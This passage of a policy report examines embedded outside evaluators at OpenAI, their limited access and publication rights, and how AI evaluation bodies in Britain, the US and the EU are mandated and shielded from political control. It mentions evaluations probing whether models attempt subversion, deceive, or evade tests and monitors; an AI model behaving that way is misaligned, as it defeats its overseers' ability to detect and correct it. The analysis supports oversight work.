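| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks on site; about eight more planned for early 2027 |

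Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good attempts. METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the selected run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. In October METR had called for a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

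Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are worth testing and hard to study from outside. But a team that spends four months on agreed claims may have little time for problems they don't cover.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). This work is useful, but closer to consulting than to independent evaluation. Transluce promises findings to both the company and the public (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo plans two public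 reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on tests, internal use and detection.

### What the evaluators may publish

Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations. In the July trial, for example, OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Readers of the summary would therefore have trouble judging how much was missing.

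Apollo got better terms in November, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A separate rule covers what employees say in conversation. If an engineer tells Apollo that a safety test was skipped, for example, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumours, but readers who learn of a refusal won't know whether it concerned a skipped test or a trivial disagreement.

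Transluce faces a wider restriction and can't share results about internal-only models with the public, according to thezvi. A developer's unreleased models may be its most capable, so the most worrying results could stay inside OpenAI.

A delay before publication is easier to defend. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the seven principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before findings are published. AISI gives developers similar time to repair flaws. A delay is reasonable if it has a fixed end date, since otherwise a developer could prevent publication indefinitely by saying the problem isn't fixed yet.

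### The Forum's five conditions

In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum set out five minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff both signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, their organisations agreed to OpenAI's narrower terms, which suggests developers hold most of the bargaining power.

1. **Independence.** Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. A developer shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the test on other business. Goodfire's position is also awkward, because The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which counts in its favour. OpenAI's protocols do cover conflict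 disclosures and cool-off periods.

2. **Different viewpoints.** OpenAI does well on the number of evaluators. But the four have mostly separate questions, so there will be few chances to compare two conclusions about the same thing. They also start with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which leaves out most of the work on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

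3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions should be temporary and protect only a short list of interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Apollo's terms go part of the way, since it can publish its own conclusions. Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is much further from what the Forum wants.

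4. **Protection from retaliation.** A developer shouldn't sue evaluators over unflattering findings, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will survive them. Short pilots make this hard to guarantee. Transluce's second assessment would bring deeper access and a look at how test results influence release decisions, but OpenAI will have seen the results of the first assessment before the second one starts.

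5. **Employee-level access.** Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of senior staff who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations. OpenAI's terms clearly fall short of this. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

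Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She added that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The company replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

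The Forum's conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who talk to them. Three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report recently lost their jobs at OpenAI. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of improper information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

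### Is limited access worth having?

The case for embedding is strongest for risks that a model could conceal. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) accepts that black-box tests are useful for a first assessment, but argues for deeper access, including to training records and checkpoints, when evaluators are looking for deception and other behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Even Apollo's restricted team will see material that outside evaluators have rarely seen.

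Embedding also lets evaluators check how a company behaves. An outside tester can find out whether a released model refuses to help a hacker, but not whether managers ignored a warning about it. Amodei's pledge included checks on company conduct. OpenAI's first four assessments don't, as thezvi points out, and to that extent OpenAI has kept only the less threatening part of the idea.

Access is also of limited use without enough time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Apollo's four months should allow more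 careful work.

The most serious objection is that the developer can end the arrangement. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord, but no law requires it to host these four organisations or keep them after an embarrassing report. A company can also limit evaluators' work without expelling them, by answering questions slowly, approving fewer interviews, or proposing a narrower scope next time.

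Rosenbacke and colleagues add that independent evaluators can inspect and warn but can't stop anything. This matters mainly when no regulator is ready to act on a warning. An evaluator who finds something dangerous can then only try to persuade the company or tell the public, and the contract may restrict what the evaluator can disclose.

Evaluators and developers' staff already belong to the same small professional circle, and sharing a building for months will tend to strengthen those ties. An honest evaluator could still give a friend's explanation more credit than it deserves. Developers, for their part, worry that evaluators will take their secrets to a rival.

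Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that evaluation on developers' terms will come to seem normal, and that it gives independent evaluation a narrow purpose centred on developers. The November agreements give this some support, since they are mostly about whether OpenAI's models, tests and monitors work as intended, which OpenAI also wants to know. Someone worried about what chatbots do to teenagers, or about mistakes in hospitals, would have chosen different questions.

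On balance, limited embedding is better than none, provided that nobody treats it as a substitute for outside testing. The July trial found real flaws, and Apollo's redaction terms are better than those METR and Redwood accepted. The main danger is that customers and legislators will hear that independent experts work inside OpenAI and assume those experts can examine whatever they want.

### Inspectors at nuclear power stations

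The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own staff at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Most sites have at least two of these resident inspectors. They have offices at the plant, walk around it, watch tests and repairs, read the operators' logs and attend meetings.

Federal regulations require a plant's owner to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual security and radiation checks. This is close to what Amodei and Altman promised, except that a power company can't withdraw it. The owner must also provide office space, and its employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

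The inspectors work for the NRC. The industry pays most of the agency's costs through compulsory fees, but a plant's owner can't choose its inspectors or stop paying because it dislikes them. An inspector can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years, which is long enough to learn a complicated site. The limit is meant to keep inspectors from becoming too attached to the people there.

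The NRC's resident inspectors report to one of its regional offices, whose managers supervise them and send specialist teams for inspections that need other skills. A resident who finds a serious problem doesn't have to persuade the plant's manager alone, because the agency can fine the owner or order the plant to shut down. Federal rules also forbid owners from punishing employees for giving the NRC safety information.

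| Feature | Resident inspectors | The AI arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Public regulator | Private firms and non-profits |
| Basis of access | Federal regulations | Agreements with the developer |
| Choice of evaluator | The regulator | The developer |
| Length of posting | Normally up to seven years | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Support after a serious finding | Regional office and a regulator that can shut the plant | The evaluator's own organisation, with no power to stop anything |

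The current AI arrangements have the opposite problem of being too short. An evaluator is unlikely to become too attached to OpenAI in six weeks, but could spend much of that time learning where things are. A limit on postings will matter more if these pilots turn into the permanent access that Amodei proposed.

Resident inspectors still miss things. The inspectors at Davis-Besse, the Ohio nuclear plant where acid ate into the reactor's lid, knew about several warning signs, including acid deposits, but didn't recognise how serious they were. OpenAI's engineers made a similar mistake with the network traffic they saw in May. People who see a place every day can get used to oddities that would alarm a visitor.

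An NRC inspector can check a valve or a procedure against the plant's licence, but AI evaluators have a harder job in this respect because nobody has written an equivalent licence for a training run. Embedded evaluators need more freedom to follow hunches than NRC inspectors do, so a list of agreed questions suits them particularly badly.

### What the team would need from the other sites

An evaluation team inside a company knows much that the evaluation body's headquarters doesn't, but it is also more exposed to the developer's influence than teams at the body's other sites. A body with several sites could reduce that influence in ways that a small evaluator working alone can't.

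The body should employ the team, set salaries, decide promotions and choose who goes to which company. The developer could object to someone because of a documented security problem or conflict of interest, but shouldn't have the power to approve each member. Evaluators should have to wait, perhaps for a year, before taking a job with a company they have examined.

Rotation is easier for a body that can offer evaluators other work. With six evaluators on three-year postings, headquarters could replace two each year, so four people would always know the company's systems. Those who leave could go to a site that tests models from outside, where they could use their knowledge to design better tests. They would need to keep the company's secrets, and headquarters shouldn't send them straight to a direct rival.

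The team should also send its findings to headquarters through a channel the developer doesn't control, before the developer can edit them. The developer could ask for redactions before publication, but only after a few security-cleared people at headquarters had read the full version. Employees should also have a private way to reach those people.

A company can switch off an evaluator's pass whatever the contract says, so access guaranteed by law would be much safer. Until there is such a law, the agreement could at least require headquarters to publish the date on which access ended or shrank and the reasons each side gave. The evaluators could then return to another site and keep their jobs, whereas a small non-profit might have to choose between standing by its findings and getting its next contract.

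Another site should review the team's work, including a random sample of its reassuring findings. Alarming results will get attention anyway, and a team that is too friendly with its hosts is more likely to miss a real danger than to report a false one. The reviewers should read the logs and write down their own conclusion before they see the team's. If the records can't leave the building, as with the devices OpenAI issued for the July trial, the reviewers will have to travel to them.

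## What sets the body's mandate and protects it from political control?

Evaluators inside a company rely on headquarters to publish what they find and to back them if the company objects. Headquarters usually relies on a government, which may have its own reasons to suppress a finding. The body's mandate (its formal tasks and powers, and the document that sets them out) partly determines how easily the government can do so.

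### Four ways to set a mandate

A ministerial decision is the quickest way to create or change an evaluation body. In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, used a speech to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). His department, DSIT, added a team on criminal misuse and ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech (*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, but the year before, AISI had listed effects on people and society among its four risk areas.

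In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Four months later, the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to Burnham still listed the institute under the old department.

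An executive order is an instruction from the American president to federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it without anyone else's approval. President Biden's order of October 2023 shaped much of the American institute's early work, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up, but the department then changed the institute's name and tasks.

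A statute is much harder to pass and, in the United States, much harder to undo. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will have 56 Senate votes after the November 2026 elections, and a standalone AI bill needs 60 to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Once the law has passed, though, a president who dislikes the body cannot abolish it without Congress.

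British statutes give less protection because a government with a comfortable majority can repeal one within weeks, though only in public and after a debate.

Under a treaty, no member can rewrite the mandate alone, but a powerful member can still get rid of the person in charge. In 2002 the United States turned against José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whom members had unanimously reappointed two years earlier. The United States, the organisation's largest funder, called a special meeting at which members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but the organisation had already replaced him.

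### What a full mandate contains

Even a law offers little protection if it leaves out the clauses that people will later fight over. A full mandate would settle:

- the body's purpose, so that a minister can't turn it into a promoter of the national AI industry
- which risks it covers, and who may add or remove one
- what access it can demand from developers
- what it must publish, how soon, and who may hold anything back
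- who appoints its head, for how long, and on what grounds anyone may dismiss them
- who sets its budget, and for how many years
- how a developer can challenge a finding or a demand for access

The table compares three existing bodies on these points.

| Clause | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ministers decide | The Commerce Department decides | The AI Act sets the main tasks |
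| Risks covered | Ministers decide | The Commerce Department decides | The Act defines "systemic risk" |
| Access | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal power |
| Publication | No legal duty | No legal duty | No general duty to publish test results |
| Choice of head | The government | The administration | The European Commission |
| Budget | The government, with Parliament's approval | Congress, yearly | Part of the EU budget |
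| Appeal | None, but findings bind nobody | None, but findings bind nobody | EU courts |

Missing clauses can also hurt developers. According to *What Should Be Done*, from a former White House adviser's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the voluntary testing programme that President Trump ordered in June 2026 soon worked like a compulsory licence, and nobody knew what a company had to do to get one. A developer can't usefully appeal against a decision without knowing which criteria it failed to meet.

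### Measuring independence

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi devised the best-known measure of formal independence in 2002 for a study of European regulators. His index scores an agency from 0 to 1 on five subjects: its head, its management board, its relations with the government and parliament, control over its money and staff, and its regulatory powers. Each subject's score is the average of several items, and the overall score is the average of the five.

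Here is how the items about the head would work for two invented evaluation bodies.

| Item | Body A | Score | Body B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of term | Five years | 0.60 | Three years | 0.20 |
| Who appoints | Government and parliament together | 0.75 | One minister | 0 |
| Dismissal | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.67 | Whenever the minister likes | 0 |
| Other government posts | Forbidden | 1 | Allowed | 0 |
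| Reappointment | Forbidden | 1 | Allowed repeatedly | 0 |
| Independence a requirement for the job | Yes | 1 | No | 0 |
| Average | | 0.84 | | 0.03 |

The index does not fully suit AI evaluators. It counts regulatory powers as a form of independence, so a body that only tests and reports can score at most 0.8. It has no item for the right to publish, which may be an evaluation body's most important protection. Its equal weights are also arbitrary, since a minister who can cut the budget at short notice may be able to control the body without dismissing anyone.

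Formal independence seems to make a difference. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop's *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) compared regulators' legal protections with how often their heads were replaced. If heads tend to lose their jobs when the government changes, they probably weren't very independent. By this measure, agencies with stronger legal protection had more actual independence, after allowing for other differences. Turnover is a rough measure, however, because a head who always does what the minister wants can also keep the job for years. Governments that write strong protections into law may also be the ones that would have left the agency alone without them.

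An earlier study of 16 western European regulators by Martino Maggetti (2007) found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. The two findings are compatible because legal protection can help on average and still fail in particular cases.

Protecting regulators from political control can also change whom governments appoint. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined more than 700 senior appointments to western European regulators and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job at agencies with more formal independence. This is probably because a government that can't dismiss a regulator later has more reason to appoint an ally. An evaluation body's rules on appointment should therefore be at least as strict as its rules on dismissal.

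### Control without a change in the law

CAISI has very little formal independence. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

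None of this required a vote, because no law set out the centre's duties. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two anonymous former officials, who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the request. The account fits the plan, reported in October, to move three of the centre's senior officials into White House offices, so it is probably right that the centre is moving closer to the White House, even if some details are wrong.

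Critics fear that officials could now alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

The second view is worth taking seriously, because distance hadn't made the centre influential. When the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre seems to have tested the model concerned only days before it went offline. According to Transformer, this work had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. The centre also has little money, about $15 million this year if we count half of a two-year $10 million loan.

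Access to the president would be more useful if the centre could also tell the public when he ignored its advice. Distance from the White House didn't protect publication, since the reports stopped months before anyone described the new arrangement. A legal duty to publish would make it much less risky for the centre to move closer to the White House.

The informal reporting line is itself a problem. A formal transfer would leave a document showing who can give the centre orders, and Congress could question that person. Without one, an adviser can phone the centre to ask for a softer conclusion while the Commerce Secretary remains formally responsible.

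### What Congress can still protect

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write the centre's existing duties into law and allow it up to $20 million. It would also order a study of whether the centre should leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. Moving it could reduce one conflict of interest, but the Energy and Commerce Secretaries both answer to the president.

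Congress has traditionally protected some agencies by forbidding the president to dismiss their leaders without a good reason, which the Supreme Court first allowed in 1935. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of misconduct. The Federation of American Scientists blames the Court's ruling in her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, among other decisions, for weakening agencies' independence. A law against dismissing CAISSI's director would therefore be an unreliable way to protect the centre's independence.

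Several other protections don't depend on limiting the president's power to dismiss people. Congress could:

- require the centre to publish each assessment by a fixed date, with a classified annex if necessary
- require it to send the full version to congressional committees on the same day as to the White House
- make the president explain in writing why he dismissed a director
- provide money for several years at a time
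- protect staff who report attempts to change a finding

The Federation also mentions *Loper Bright*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The wording of the law therefore matters more than it used to, and if Congress wants the centre to have access to unreleased models, it should say so explicitly.

A bolder option would be to put the evaluation body under Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The head of that office serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive tasks, such as ordering spending cuts. An evaluation body would lose little from that restriction, because its job is to collect and report evidence. But it might struggle to get help from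 intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, and it would have to satisfy several hundred members of Congress.

### AISI's friends in government

AISI has prospered even though it is part of the government and has no legal protection of its own. This is evidence against the view that independence requires distance from government.

AISI was close to the prime minister before it moved to the Cabinet Office. From August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised him on AI, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She split her time between the two jobs and reported directly to him and the science secretary. In September 2026 she gave up both posts and became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which is meant to drive all of the government's AI strategy, including growth.

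AISI would score lower on Gilardi's index because it lets Leung, a senior figure, hold a second government post. That post is with a taskforce that wants businesses to use AI, which could find it inconvenient if AISI's findings delayed a popular model. But Leung can also explain a worrying result to people who can act on it, which CAISSI's staff apparently couldn't do during the Mythos crisis. There is no public evidence that her two roles have led AISI to soften a finding.

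The Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose* proposed early on that AISI's forerunner report directly to the prime minister. The think tank later said AISI should become an independent body at arm's length from ministers. A new body may need a powerful patron to get staff and money, but once it has them it may also need protection from that patron's control.

The extra £120 million that The Straits Times reported in October 2026 equals almost two years of AISI's recent budget. But ministers gave this money at their own discretion, and future ministers could decide not to fund AISI as generously.

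AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill has worried MPs since at least 2024, when Computer Weekly reported their concern about suggestions that AISI couldn't get unreleased models. This dependence also gives ministers more leverage over AISI, because developers may cooperate partly to stay on good terms with the government.

On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI. The next day he read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs, in an exchange transcribed in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI thought, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The directors also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human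 control, calls for global action*.

This blunt public letter does not prove AISI's independence, because the prime minister asked AISI to publish it, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* makes clear. Burnham was launching a campaign for an international agreement on AI safety, and the letter supported his case. A better test would be whether AISI would write a letter telling a prime minister that his plans were unsafe, and whether the public would see it.

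If ministers did suppress such a letter, we might not find out. AISI's staff have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint, and the institute keeps its methods and some of its research aims secret. Parliament has also had trouble reaching AISI. In September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when MPs were away.

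AISI's best protection from political control at the moment is probably its staff. Many of them could earn far more elsewhere, so a minister who rewrote their findings might soon lose the people who produce them. That protection is fragile. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, has warned that random reorganisations also make civil servants leave, according to Raconteur, and if the best staff had already left, the risk of further resignations would deter a minister less.

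### Legal powers inside the European Commission

The EU's AI Office has the powers that AISI lacks. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand that the developer of a general-purpose model provide documents and access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a serious risk, which can lead to an evaluation. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

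These powers belong to the Commission as a whole, however. The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024 and could reorganise it by another. The Commission would keep the powers, but the evaluators might end up working for people with different priorities.

Commissioners promise not to take instructions from national governments, so a member state can't simply order the AI Office to leave a company it favours alone. The office is less protected from the Commission's own interests. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, whose government has attacked European rules on technology companies, and it wants European businesses to adopt AI faster. Officials testing an American model could produce a damning report just as their superiors were trying to settle a tariff dispute.

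The EU has already created a more independent body, the European Central Bank. The bank's president serves a single eight-year term, and a treaty forbids the bank from taking instructions from governments or other EU institutions. The AI Office has stronger powers over developers than any other body in this comparison, but far less protection from political control than the bank.

### A separate regulator for Britain?

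On 18 November 2026 the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed giving these powers to a new organisation rather than to AISI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in the country's protection against AI risks, including the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of any power to stop a dangerous release.

Under the new arrangement summarised by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI would give them technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the limits. It could require independent checks of a developer's claims, pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service.

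At present, if AISI finds that a model due out in ten days gives useful help with making a pathogen, it tells the developer, which can fix the problem, delay the release or release the model as planned. Under the committee's plan, the regulator could stop the release if the finding crossed a limit that ministers had already set. The plan would also improve accountability, because if the model later caused an outbreak, Parliament could see whether ministers had set the limit too high, AISI had tested badly or the regulator had failed to act.

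The other main argument for separation is that developers will be more candid with a body that can't punish them, because they risk less by cooperating. If AISI could impose fines, developers would start bringing their lawyers to meetings. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly concluded in 2024 that AISI should not become a regulator. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta helped develop that report, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. They had an obvious interest in keeping AISI friendly, but they also knew better than most people what developers would be willing to tell it.

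American air safety offers some support for separation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft, and Congress has barred the use of its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board began inside the Department of Transportation in 1967. Congress later made it fully independent because it often had to criticise the department's safety regulators. The Secretary of Transportation can reject the board's recommendations but must respond to them within 90 days. The board's independence from the president is less secure. The law protects its members from dismissal, but Trump dismissed one of them in May 2025.

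The candour argument has a weakness, though. If AISI passes everything it learns to the regulator, developers will treat a conversation with AISI as a conversation with the regulator, but the regulator can't act if AISI tells it nothing. The law would need to make AISI share some of what it learns but not all. For example, AISI could be required to report any result that crosses a danger threshold, while keeping a developer's explanations and early drafts to itself.

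The main argument against separating the regulator from AISI is that it might split Britain's one team of experts in two. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) suggests making AISI the regulator because of its technical expertise. ControlAI, a campaign group, also wants AISI to become a regulator, with the power to license developers. A separate regulator with no experts of its own would struggle to argue with a developer's engineers. If it hired 30 of AISI's 100 or so technical staff, it would weaken the institute whose evidence it needed.

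AISI could second specialists to the regulator for particular cases, as long as nobody tested a model and then ruled on the same result. The regulator would still need a small permanent technical team, but it could leave most of the testing to AISI and private evaluators.

**Delay** is harder to avoid. The Oxford Internet Institute warned in its summary of the 2024 report that Britain could fall behind while it set up a new agency. Even with an existing regulator, Ofcom, the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 and its first main duties on illegal content took effect only in March 2025. A new AI regulator would need a bill, a chief executive, offices and staff before it could start writing rules. Parliament could shorten the wait by giving a minister temporary power, with an expiry date, to demand access and block a release.

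Another objection to giving one organisation so much power is political. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball argues that an AI licensing body would face pressure from both the industry and opponents of AI. That is a reason to define the regulator's powers narrowly and to keep the evidence outside the regulator, so that a regulator under pressure can't adjust the facts to suit its decision.

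On balance the committee is right to separate the two jobs, provided the same law protects AISI. A bill that created only the regulator would leave ministers free to rename AISI, move it or change which risks it covers, as they have already done, and so to control the evidence everyone else depends on.

Britain has a good model for a protected adviser. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the public finances but doesn't set taxes or spending. A 2011 law gives it complete discretion over how it does its work, and the government can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a committee of MPs.

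Even so, a government can bypass an adviser it can't control. In September 2022 the chancellor announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. Markets reacted badly, he lost his job within weeks, and Parliament later gave the OBR the power to assess very large measures without being asked. AISI should likewise have the right to open an evaluation and publish the result without a minister's request.

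The government hasn't committed to any of this. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the committee in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham's plan of 30 November calls for independent experts to check developers, but his office's announcement doesn't mention a new regulator.

### Does spreading the sites help?

Spreading a body across several sites may make it harder for politicians to control, depending on who the sites answer to and whether each can publish on its own.

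Branch offices of a single government offer almost no protection from political control. When Burnham moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, a branch in Manchester or San Francisco would have moved with it. Local politicians might defend a branch from closure to protect its jobs, as members of the US Congress have often done with military bases, but they would have little reason to care about its findings. They might even add to the political pressure if a developer planned to build a data centre nearby.

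Sites with different political hosts can better protect the body from political control. Suppose each host has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of trying to suppress an embarrassing finding, and assume for now that the hosts act independently. A body with one host then has a 10% chance of staying silent.

| Rule for a body with five hosts | Chance that the finding stays hidden |
|---|---|
| Any site may publish alone | 0.001% |
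| Headquarters must approve, and one host controls it | 10% |
| Every host must agree | 41% |

The same five hosts can therefore make the body almost impossible to silence or four times as easy. Requiring every host to agree gives each government a veto, even though the rule feels cooperative and diplomats tend to like it.

The first figure is too optimistic because every site would need to know about the finding and governments influence one another. One powerful government could pressure several hosts, or the developers that supply all of them, as the White House did when it asked companies to withhold models from AISI. Hosts with different interests protect the body better than a larger number of similar hosts.

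Two hosts can differ widely even within one country. The US federal government has mostly left AI companies to police themselves. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has released recommendations for compulsory independent testing and for a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). An evaluation site that answered to California could probably keep publishing if the White House silenced CAISSI.

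A state site in California would face its own political pressures, because several of the largest developers are based there and the state benefits from the taxes they pay. Congress could also override the state's rules by law. The site wouldn't have the classified information that some tests require, so a federal order could still stop the most sensitive work.

To benefit from having several hosts, a body should write its publication rule before it chooses them. Each site should be able to publish its unclassified findings after a fixed delay for repairs and security checks, even if headquarters objects. Each site should also deposit a sealed copy of each report with a site under a different government before any minister sees it. Classified findings couldn't be shared this way, but the site could still record that a report existed and when it went to the minister.

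## Can national institutes act as sites of one international body?

Leaving a sealed report with a site under another government requires an agreement between the two governments. Nine countries and the European Union already belong to a network that could arrange one, but the network cannot compel its members to act.

### The network and its members

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science grew out of a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where ten countries and the EU signed a promise to cooperate (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). Germany and Italy signed but didn't get seats of their own. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the American government instead named Kenya as the last founding member.

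The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France is effectively represented twice, as a member itself and through the EU. India and China are not members, although India has a national institute.

The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Members dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego, as the British and American institutes had already done with their own names, and Britain became the network's coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The coordinator's main task for 2026 was to turn the members' discussions into written guidance. The joint tests and the best-practice document are the network's main products so far.

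*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by Adan, Guest and Araujo, described the network just before its first meeting in November 2024 as more like a gathering of separate bodies than a single body. The network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. It now has a coordinator, but apparently still has no voting rules or budget of its own.

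The network can't order Japan to test a model, Australia to use a common method or the United States to hand over a result. If two members disagree about a finding, nobody can settle it. The network is looser than a federation because its members haven't given the centre any powers.

That does little harm while members are comparing methods, since nobody loses much by joining in. It matters more when one member controls something the others need.

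### How AISI lost access to new models

In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The same month, the United States temporarily stopped foreigners from using either model. In August, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners that could use their most sensitive models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

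Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it was working with the American government to widen access to partners at home and abroad, according to the Greek news report *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* on enikos.gr. The company may therefore have already needed the government's permission.

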